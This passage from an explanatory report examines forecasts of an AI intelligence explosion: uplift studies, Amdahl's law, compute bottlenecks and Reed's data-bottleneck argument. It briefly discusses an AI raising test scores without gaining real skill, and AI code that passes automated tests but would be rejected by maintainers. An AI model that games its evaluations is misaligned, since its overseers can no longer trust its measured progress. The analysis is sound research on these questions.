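*m* is also the harder of the two to estimate. Relying mostly on surveys, the forecasters estimated that a top researcher at an AI company learns 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one does. They then had to guess how quickly AI would improve from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's. Lifland says that almost nobody has publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves, so they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range at other tasks. That history is a weak guide, since AI took decades to cross that range in chess and much less time in some other fields.

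The estimate of β has a somewhat better basis, because the forecasters chose a value that fits how AI software has improved since the 2010s, when their simulation starts. But that trend comes from human research, and ideas could become harder to find at a different rate once AI does the research.

### Counting researchers instead of judging their taste

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden looked for the same kind of feedback without estimating taste directly. According to AI Futures Project, they relied mainly on how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. If a new method lets a company run an AI researcher on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has.

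The key number in this approach is *r*, the number of times the AI workforce doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of the workforce takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so an *r* above 1 makes the doublings come faster and faster, leading to an explosion. If *r* is 2, for instance, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the previous one.

The main advantage of counting parallel AI workers is that researchers can measure past gains in efficiency, whereas they have little data on research taste. But better software also makes AI more capable, which the count leaves out, so Davidson and Houlden adjusted their estimate upward. AI Futures Project thinks the number of parallel workers is a much less natural unit than the quality of their research taste. Its objection is strongest where extra workers would have to share the same chips. A company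 that doubles its researchers without adding chips can't run twice as many experiments, though researchers with better taste may choose better ones.

Both approaches apply only once AI has taken over the research. METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, assumes AI never fully does so, and does not model taste separately. It still projects that companies will produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035, as AI automates more of the work and computing power grows. Research could therefore become vastly faster while people still did a small part of it, though how small depends on which tasks are hard to automate.

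### How much AI speeds up research now

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks. If it does those tasks almost instantly, people have 75% to 50% of the work left, so the uplift is 1.33x to 2x. He describes his inputs as educated guesses.

Experiments have given lower figures. In METR's first study, from 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. A later study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this understates the benefit, because developers who found AI especially useful were less willing to join a study that required them to do some of their work without it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Lifland that this reluctance has since become so common that METR struggles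 to measure the speedup at all.

Staff at AI companies report much more uplift. In surveys at Anthropic, the average estimate of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. The estimated gain over working without AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 25% to 300%. Employees of an AI company may well exaggerate, and METR's first study shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. If they always exaggerated the gain by the same factor, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold, but the exaggeration may have grown too. People increasingly use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, which makes them feel more productive without advancing their main projects as much. Greenblatt thinks AI was writing over 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but that most of this code had little value.

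Outside estimates fall in between. In 2026, Greenblatt put the uplift from AI at 1.7x for all labor in AI research, and Kokotajlo put it at about 2x for coding. Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20x. By his estimate, AI was therefore a long way from replacing human coders, but it could get there quickly if the gain doubled every few months.

AI can already run some research projects by itself. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported record results on three benchmarks, two for training language models efficiently and one for making code run faster on graphics chips. Recursive's system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when only a weaker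 one is available to supervise it. The agents came up with their own ideas and did better than human researchers.

In each of these projects, people chose the problem and a way to score the results. This fits Greenblatt's argument that AI research is unusually easy to automate, but choosing the problem is a large part of research taste. In the debate with Patel, Greenblatt said that AI could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

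### Early tests of research taste

The results that most favor a fast takeoff come from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In its preliminary findings, which the AI Futures forecasters cited in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. Lifland responded by slightly raising his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much difference good taste makes, and both changes make an intelligence explosion more likely. At the same time, the forecasters began to count the time needed to train a new model with each round of improvements, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

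Developers are also training AI to choose experiments. An AI agent can think of far more experiments than it has the chips to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Weston and Foerster (2026) trained models to rank the candidates, so that the agent spends its computing power on the most promising ones. Companies could train such models on their own past experiments, at least where a score shows which ones succeeded.

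Another test compared the next step Claude would take in a research project with the step a person had taken. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the project turned out, judged which was better. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.7's step half the time and Mythos's step 60% of the time. The blog post concludes that human taste is no longer better than AI's. But the AI took over just before the person went on a detour, when the human choice was likely to look poor in hindsight, and the judge may have favored ideas like its own. So the improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with people.

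AI does worse when nobody can check the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test includes only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Human researchers would agree with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, only nine more than expected from guessing.

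These results don't contradict P-Zero's, since the two groups tested different models on different kinds of research. They suggest that AI may learn to choose good experiments well before it can judge which questions are worth asking. *TASTE* leaves open how well taste on checkable problems will carry over to other problems. It suggests that training on any one hard-to-check benchmark probably doesn't improve judgment very widely, because models would otherwise be much stronger already.

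## How the tasks AI cannot do limit the speed-up

As long as people have to do part of AI research, their part limits how fast the whole can go. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of that limit. Suppose that AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and that the rest takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of that work 30 times as fast, those 90 days shrink to 3, but the other 10 remain. The whole project then takes 13 days, which is 7.7 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than 10 times as fast.

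| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 30 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 7.7x | 9.9x | 10x |
| 99% | 23x | 91x | 100x |
| 100% | 30x | 1,000x | None |

As AI gets faster at the work it can do, the overall speed-up depends more on the share of work it cannot do. If AI does 90% of the work 30 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 7.7x. Making the AI 1,000 times as fast raises this only to 9.9x, whereas extending the slower AI to 99% of the work triples the 7.7x speed-up to 23x.

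*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to science. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that each build on the last, AI can make science at most about 10 times as fast. The paper describes this as consistent with a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. But five years would require a 20-fold speed-up, so the insights could take up no more than 5% of the time. The limit also holds only if AI doesn't speed up the insights, which is less certain now that AI has proved major conjectures with new ideas.

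Helping people with their remaining work can speed up a project more than making AI faster at its own share. If AI's advice let people do the last 10 days of work in 5, the 100-day project would take 8 days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI technology: the same chips can do more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Under Amdahl's law, only the second raises the upper limit on the speed-up.

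### Trading researchers for computing power

An AI that could do every research task would still need chips to run its experiments, but researchers and chips can partly replace each other. Researchers with better judgment learn more from each experiment, and a company with plenty of chips can try ideas without thinking hard about each one.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *K* be computing power, *L* the amount of research labor and *Y* the resulting research progress, all starting at 1. If the two inputs have equal weight:

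Y = [ ½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose AI multiplies research labor by 100 and the company gets no new chips. If σ is 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and progress becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98 times as fast. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and progress becomes (0.5 + 5)², or about 30 times as fast. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *KL*.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor | Upper limit |
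|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 6x | 15x | 32x |
| 1 | 10x | 100x | None |
| 2 | 30x | 2,550x | None |

An elasticity below 1 means that the inputs are complements. Some experiments need chips, and more thinking cannot replace them, so extra researchers eventually end up waiting for results. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can keep making up for a shortage of chips with better ideas and experiment designs.

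### What the data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies use 2% more computing power per employee when its relative price falls by 1%, the elasticity is 2. The 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes.

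The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the training runs of the best models. Such experiments became more expensive because the models grew quickly. The estimate was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected, but if it changed, both could be distorted. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some salaries come from job advertisements. Although they describe their results as qualitatively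 similar in every check, calculating chip prices differently lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

Ho and Whitfill found similar problems in their survey of the debate for Epoch AI. Researchers often estimate the effort behind AI progress by counting published papers, but ideas spread between fields. Language models, for instance, use a technique inspired by work on computer vision. The usual economic model was also designed for economies that grow by a few percent a year, not for a research workforce that grows a thousandfold.

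Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, the returns to research, were above 1, which is high enough for an explosion if chips don't matter. They also estimated that chips account for about two-thirds of research spending. With an elasticity of exactly 1, this would cut *r* to a third of its value, below the threshold of 1. Scarce chips could therefore prevent an explosion even without a hard limit on the speed of research.

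One proposed experiment would give researchers random computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, though few organizations have enough chips to try this at the largest scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues were still calling for a randomized experiment in September 2026, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggested that AI companies could run it more cheaply with AI workers. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

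### Experiments on AI researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, is the most relevant experiment so far. It measured how much computing power an AI can save by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

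Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this figure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as before, though the confidence interval included no improvement.

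Skill can therefore replace some computing power, at least on small tasks with quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient. The models' final scores, regardless of the computing time used, also showed no recent acceleration. None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers had a model classify contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The experiment doesn't measure the elasticity, because it didn't vary labor and chips over a wide range. Even if a model can halve the computing time today, its successors could reach a limit before they cut it by 99%.

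AI agents currently waste much of their chip time. In *ComputeWise* (2026), agents spent only 52% of their chip time on necessary work and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the chips idle for the remaining 26%. The study selected tasks where waste persisted, so these figures don't show how common it is. Even if they were typical, eliminating all the waste would less than double the useful work per chip, and a company could do so only once. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave an agent faster chips for eight projects and found no consistent improvement. The agent's weakness was in designing experiments. METR (2026) found that agents tend to beat people when budgets are small but lose to them when budgets are large, because returns on additional spending diminish sooner for agents than for people.

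Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that for the whole feedback loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make research 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers' reported fourfold speed-up, even if accurate, works out at about 9% per point. They think the true figure is lower but rising.

Jaffe and Sherburn added the improvement in experiment selection to this calculation. If AI ran the whole laboratory, the acceleration would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only under the more favorable half of those assumptions, and not at all if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. A lasting need for human researchers could weaken the feedback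 loop even if AI became very good at choosing experiments.

### Lambert's case for slower progress

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to help improve AI without causing a fast takeoff. In the newsletter's *State of play of AI progress*, he replied to *AI 2027*, arguing that research could speed up as much as the scenario claims only if the main difficulties were writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience, researchers spend much of their time looking through data, developing intuitions and taking expensive gambles on them. When he helped build the model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions unexpectedly improved its math. He calls this a lucky find rather than something an AI could have reached by steadily raising a score.

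Lambert also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", that further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. A modern chatbot combines a model with search, memory and tools for running code, so improving any one component makes less difference to the whole. Training has become more complicated too. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else.

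The same essay uses Amdahl's law to argue that adding more agents will soon stop helping. A researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day for them. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. He also doubts that executives will let AI spend billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power without supervision. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, even if AI can replace most remote workers.

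Some of Lambert's evidence is out of date. In 2025 he saw no sign that language models would surpass people as dramatically as DeepMind's program AlphaGo had in Go, but AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Those results are easy to check, however, so they are weaker evidence about the messy work that he considers the core of AI research.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives a more general version of the argument about adding agents. A second identical factory doubles production, but a second identical research team only repeats the first team's discoveries. Some steps must also happen in order. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, then build them, then test them.

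Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and experiment logs instantly. But coordination methods would have to keep improving as the workforce grew. If they improved too slowly, an intelligence explosion would take longer or might not happen. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to see when they begin to duplicate one another's work. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They find it hard to believe that millions of AI researchers would make a negligible difference, and think the growing cost of research may slow progress only slightly.

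### Working around the bottlenecks

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment in American manufacturing at about 0.7. Applied to AI research, with labor and equipment weighted equally, this would limit the speed-up from unlimited AI labor to about sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the estimate is a poor guide here. It comes from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labor by many thousands. It also measures the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

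Companies could also shift to research that needs less computing power. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, create better training data or improve the software that surrounds a model. If any one of these approaches kept working, a shortage of chips would not stop progress. Forethought also disputes that experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Over the previous decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments of that size were possible, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is a strong reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate.

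Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic changes that help large models most also tend to require the most computing power to find and test. A company that avoided compute-heavy experiments could make many small discoveries and miss the important ones. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought abundant AI labor might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but they were very unsure.

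AI could also redesign the research process around its own weaknesses. Suppose that people spend 10% of a project's original time choosing problems, checking code and writing reports, but AI is bad only at choosing problems, which takes 1%. If people do only that and AI does the rest, Amdahl's limit rises from 10x to 100x. Factories may need years to reorganize around a new supply of labor, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganize AI research in days or weeks.

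It concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, chips would matter little at the start of an explosion but could limit its later stages. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to rule out an earlier limit.

### The time needed to retrain models

Better training methods help only once a company has trained a model with them. A new pretraining method usually requires a new training run, which may take months. The AI Futures forecasters added this delay to their simulation in August 2026. Some other improvements, such as more efficient code for running an existing model, can take effect almost immediately.

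Suppose that each new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast, each round still takes just over three months, so the process is only about twice as fast. Research can continue during the training run, but only with the old model. A company could shorten the run by training a smaller model or using more efficient algorithms. It would then have to choose between getting a new model sooner and using the savings to make it more capable.

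### Sudden jumps

A bottleneck may disappear suddenly. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes. In military use, it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Hughes used it for a single technical or social problem that held back a whole system, as often happened in the development of electric power. Engineers concentrate on such a problem, and once they solve it, the system can advance rapidly.

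Mollick's main example is making slides, where AI models could already summarize a book well but were limited by poor image generation. Image generators were too unreliable to draw whole slides, so the models had to write code to lay out each one, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could produce clear text, and Google's NotebookLM application could suddenly make presentations in almost any style.

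Mollick also describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of medical evidence. The researchers estimated that people would have needed about 12 work-years. But the AI could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases. Giving the AI access to email and the files might quickly remove much of this bottleneck. Other bottlenecks don't depend on AI's abilities, such as the time a clinical trial needs to recruit patients and see what happens to them.

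Amdahl's law shows how much research could speed up when AI takes over the last tasks that need people. If AI does 99% of research 1,000 times as fast as people, and people still do the other 1%, research as a whole goes 91 times as fast. Once AI can also do that 1% at the same speed, research goes 1,000 times as fast. For years before that, AI could have become much faster at most of the work with little effect on overall progress. Slow progress while people are still needed is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

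The size of the jump depends on the next bottleneck. If half of the last 1% is human judgment and the other half is waiting for training runs, automating the judgment raises the speed-up only from 91x to about 167x. Uneven abilities can also cause a burst of progress that soon stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Further improvements to that process save almost nothing until AI also improves the other one.

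## Whether automated research would produce superintelligence in every field

If AI got past these bottlenecks and did all AI research without people, it would be excellent at improving AI. But superintelligence must also cover medicine, management, engineering and nearly everything else people do with their minds. Many forecasts assume that these abilities would follow within about a year, because, as Chalmers argued, an AI could build another AI with the skills it lacks. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He thinks superintelligence is possible, and he expects the world to look very different in 50 years. But he thinks AI will have to reach superintelligence by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

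### Four premises

Reed's argument depends on four premises:

1. An AI becomes good at most things only by practicing them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing examples.

If all four are true, AI companies can get the data only by putting AI to work throughout the economy or by recreating parts of the economy themselves. For example, a company could build factories where workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed credits earlier versions of the argument to Herbie Bradley, who made it in a series of tweets, and to Patel, who wrote in 2025 about a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

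Reed's evidence that skill needs practice is that AI could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it still lost at tic-tac-toe and was nowhere near able to work as a lawyer. A single general ability that grew steadily would not produce such results. But AI can also get better at a task by training on a different one, as in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, where training on math improved coding.

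For most jobs, the internet has no record of someone doing the work step by step, but this shortage is easy to miss because it has so many descriptions and so much advice. Programming is the major exception, since a program is itself text. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude learned to write persuasively about the game, which is different from learning to win it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for its absence to get AI as good at programming as it is now. He thinks most other work is in that position today.

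Better learning methods can get more out of a small amount of data, but they can't make up for having none. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most. An AI might propose excellent designs, but he thinks it would need advice from soldiers at the front and would have to see its first prototypes crash. How much this limit matters depends on how often data is missing entirely rather than just scarce.

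### Goodhart's law and the limits of simulation

Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice would not be enough. The first is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a call center rewards its staff for short calls, they may hang up on customers with difficult problems. An isolated AI that improved itself against a test of management would risk raising its scores without producing better managers, because it would have no real company on which to check them.

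A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that automated researchers make many versions of an AI and keep those with the highest scores on a management test. Each score is the AI's real skill plus an error caused by quirks of the test. If skill and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then on average:

real advantage / measured advantage = Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(error))

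Var, the variance, measures how much each quantity varies between versions. If skill and error vary equally, a version that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better. If the error has nine times the variance, the version is only 1 point better. In this model, a poor test slows progress but doesn't stop it. Reed expects something worse, an AI that only appears to approach superintelligence. That would require the AI to find ways of raising its score that add nothing to its skill or even reduce it, which becomes more likely the longer it trains against the same test.

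His second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Information about what millions of people want doesn't exist until they choose what to buy, so even a perfect simulator couldn't calculate whether a neighborhood will pay for another noodle shop. Reed compares an AI leaving the data center to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning a strategy, and the other players make it useless about five minutes into the game.

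People face the same uncertainty, however. An experienced restaurant owner can't know in advance whether a new restaurant will succeed, and a superintelligent AI would only need to guess better and adjust faster than the owner. But the owner has the advantage of having run other restaurants, so the point about markets is a good reason to think that AI needs some real experience, though it doesn't establish how much.

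### Checking the evidence

Reed argues that scores can mislead, citing a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that "AI auto-graders" accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. The finding comes from a March 2026 study by METR, though the graders in that study were ordinary automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one.

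Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 68%, so 34% approval would count as 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Some of these were only untidy or ignored a project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

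The study partly supports Reed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more changes passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would accept barely rose. The next model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Over the whole period, the acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This is weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if METR includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

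The study also covers only models from 2024 and 2025 and small changes, which averaged about 17 lines when people wrote them. The AI had one attempt at each change and couldn't revise it after a reviewer's comments, though human programmers usually can. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests are often too strict for a benchmark because programmers write them to check one particular solution. METR looked for such cases and found only one among 27 problems.

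Reed's other main piece of evidence is that companies still build training exercises for AI one at a time. He describes an engineer who spends a week fixing a single weakness of a leading model. His source is Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that makes programming exercises for AI developers. Mechanize says one engineer is responsible for each exercise, which typically takes about a week. The engineer thinks of a task that current models fail, builds an automatic grader and then studies many failed attempts to check that the model is at fault, not the grader. But the engineers direct AI agents that write most of the code, and AI has already taken over part of the process. The best exercises also combine several kinds of difficulty, so each one may address more than one weakness.

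Barber and Denain, who interviewed or heard from 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per exercise. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such training material. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 exercises. Developers can therefore acquire a great many exercises even if each is built separately, though this approach suggests they don't expect skill in one kind of work to spread to all the others by itself.

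### Broad ability without a rapid rise

A commenter in the online debate about automated research reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. On this view, AI could automate routine AI research by making its own checkable exercises, which would fill some of its gaps and might produce an AI capable in most fields. But human researchers have made little progress in turning certain skills into such exercises, and automated researchers might do no better. They would take months instead of years to find the improvements that existing chips make easy, and would then run out. Unless one of those improvements was a breakthrough, AI would not become vastly superhuman until companies had much more computing power or it had spent as many years on the problem as people would have needed.

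Another commenter expects language models to automate all the research that improves language models, but thinks this kind of AI can never become fully general. Automated research would then very quickly reach the limits of language models without producing superintelligence.

Wide deployment would solve Reed's problem, but it would not solve this shortage of ideas and computing power. The argument is strongest if nobody can measure the missing skill. But the ability to learn quickly, which Patel and Greenblatt both regard as one of AI's main weaknesses, can be measured at least in part, for example by counting how many rounds of an unfamiliar video game a model needs to play before it plays well. AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show that it can find unexpected ideas when a computer can check them, so it might also find better ways to learn, though it would still need enough chips to test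 them.

### Learning on the job

An AI that learned new work as quickly as a person would not need to practice every job beforehand. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) bases its main reply to Reed on this point. It accepts that a trained model does badly at unfamiliar work. A network trained on chess, for example, cannot play Go. But a method of learning can apply much more widely than any one model trained with it. AlphaZero's method worked for both games. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound.

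Reed anticipated this reply and asks how researchers in an isolated data center could tell which of two learning methods is better without a wide range of real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes developing a method on coding and math, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialized accounting software and convoluted government computer systems. Researchers would keep changing the method until it worked on all of these, and would also try it on a few real-world tasks. Like Byrnes, Forethought points out that evolution produced a general learner without aiming for one, so a company that deliberately looks for a general method should find it easier.

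This answer is good for skills a learner can pick up from quick feedback. It is weaker for work whose results take years to appear, because tests on video games and accounting software wouldn't show whether a method can learn from a single result that takes five years to arrive.

In his debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt estimated that AI can learn as much about a large, unfamiliar program in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks. After that, its understanding levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the program for two years. Models from a year or two earlier could match perhaps a day of human study. Greenblatt expects developers to improve this skill by training AI in many situations where it has to work out what is going on, use limited resources and recover from mistakes. A model trained this way could learn on the job to be an engineer at the chipmaker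 TSMC.

Patel was not convinced, because the very clever people he knows aren't much use in fields they don't understand. He doubts that a brilliant new graduate could take charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt asked how long the graduate would have to prepare. He thinks most fields are fairly shallow, so a good generalist with time to practice and talk to people would do well.

Today's models are still a long way from learning like people. Forethought estimates that they learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes, and it is unclear how much this has improved. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that a start-up called Noeri has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning after their release. Noeri describes most current AI as "trained once and then frozen".

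If someone does work out how to make AI learn as efficiently as a person, the effect could be sudden. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person with the same amount of computing would therefore quickly become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to expect that AI will automate its own research before it learns that efficiently, or that efficient learning will need much more computing than the brain uses. Kokotajlo replied to the same essay that automated research would bring the solution forward. If people would have needed until 2032 to teach AI to learn on the job, automated researchers might do it within a year of taking over the research.

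Forethought concedes that automated researchers would have a handicap. Much of their skill would come from the huge amount that people have written about current methods, but nobody would have written about the methods they invented. They would also have no human experts to copy once they were better than all of them. Forethought thinks these problems would at most double the length of an intelligence explosion, and that progress would still accelerate. Its example is an explosion that takes four months to get from human level to a somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the times become six months and a month and a half. The example assumes that the handicap is the same at every step. Later steps could slow down more if new methods became harder to master the further they were from anything people had written.

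The most useful test would be to put successive models into jobs unlike anything in their training and count the hours of experience they need to match a competent employee. If that number falls steeply with each new model, including in jobs outside software, Reed's argument becomes much weaker. If models improve quickly only in fields where developers have already built training exercises, his claim about practice is probably right.

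### Where the experience would come from

Even an AI that learns efficiently needs data to learn from, and AI companies may be able to collect it faster than Reed expects. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. Four months of recording would give AI more than 300 years of experience in each job.

How long the recording would have to go on depends on how efficiently AI learns. Suppose that a person needs 10,000 hours of experience to master a job, and that 1,000 workers each record 160 hours a month:

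| Experience the AI needs, compared with a person | Hours of recordings | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10,000 | About 2 days |
| 100 times as much | 1 million | About 6 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 million | About 5 years |

The table also shows that the claim about missing data depends heavily on the claim about learning. If AI learned as efficiently as humans do, the shortage of data would hardly matter for a common job, but at a thousandth of that efficiency it could hold AI back for years.

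The table omits some limits of recordings. Three hundred years of experience recorded in four-month pieces doesn't show any year-long project in full, so an AI could see thousands of decisions about product launches without seeing how most of the products sold. Recordings also show only what the worker did, while people who practice find out what happens after they make a mistake. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera, explained their work aloud and answered the AI's questions, the first attempt would probably fail. Companies would need months of recordings and then more time to learn how to use them. He expects such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years.

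Deployed AI could supply the missing practice. Patel pointed out in 2025 that copies of a model could pool what they learn, so that one AI would in effect learn every job at once. If 100,000 copies each worked for a day, together they would gain the experience of about 274 years of daily work. Some of this has begun. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, can use data from its users to build training exercises.

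On this reply, superintelligence needs wide deployment, as Reed concludes, but deployment doesn't have to be slow. Patel himself thinks that an AI able to learn on the job might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further improvement in its algorithms. In Bradley's version of the argument, though, the experience that AI has collected may go out of date, because the economy changes as AI takes over some tasks, and the remaining tasks change with it.

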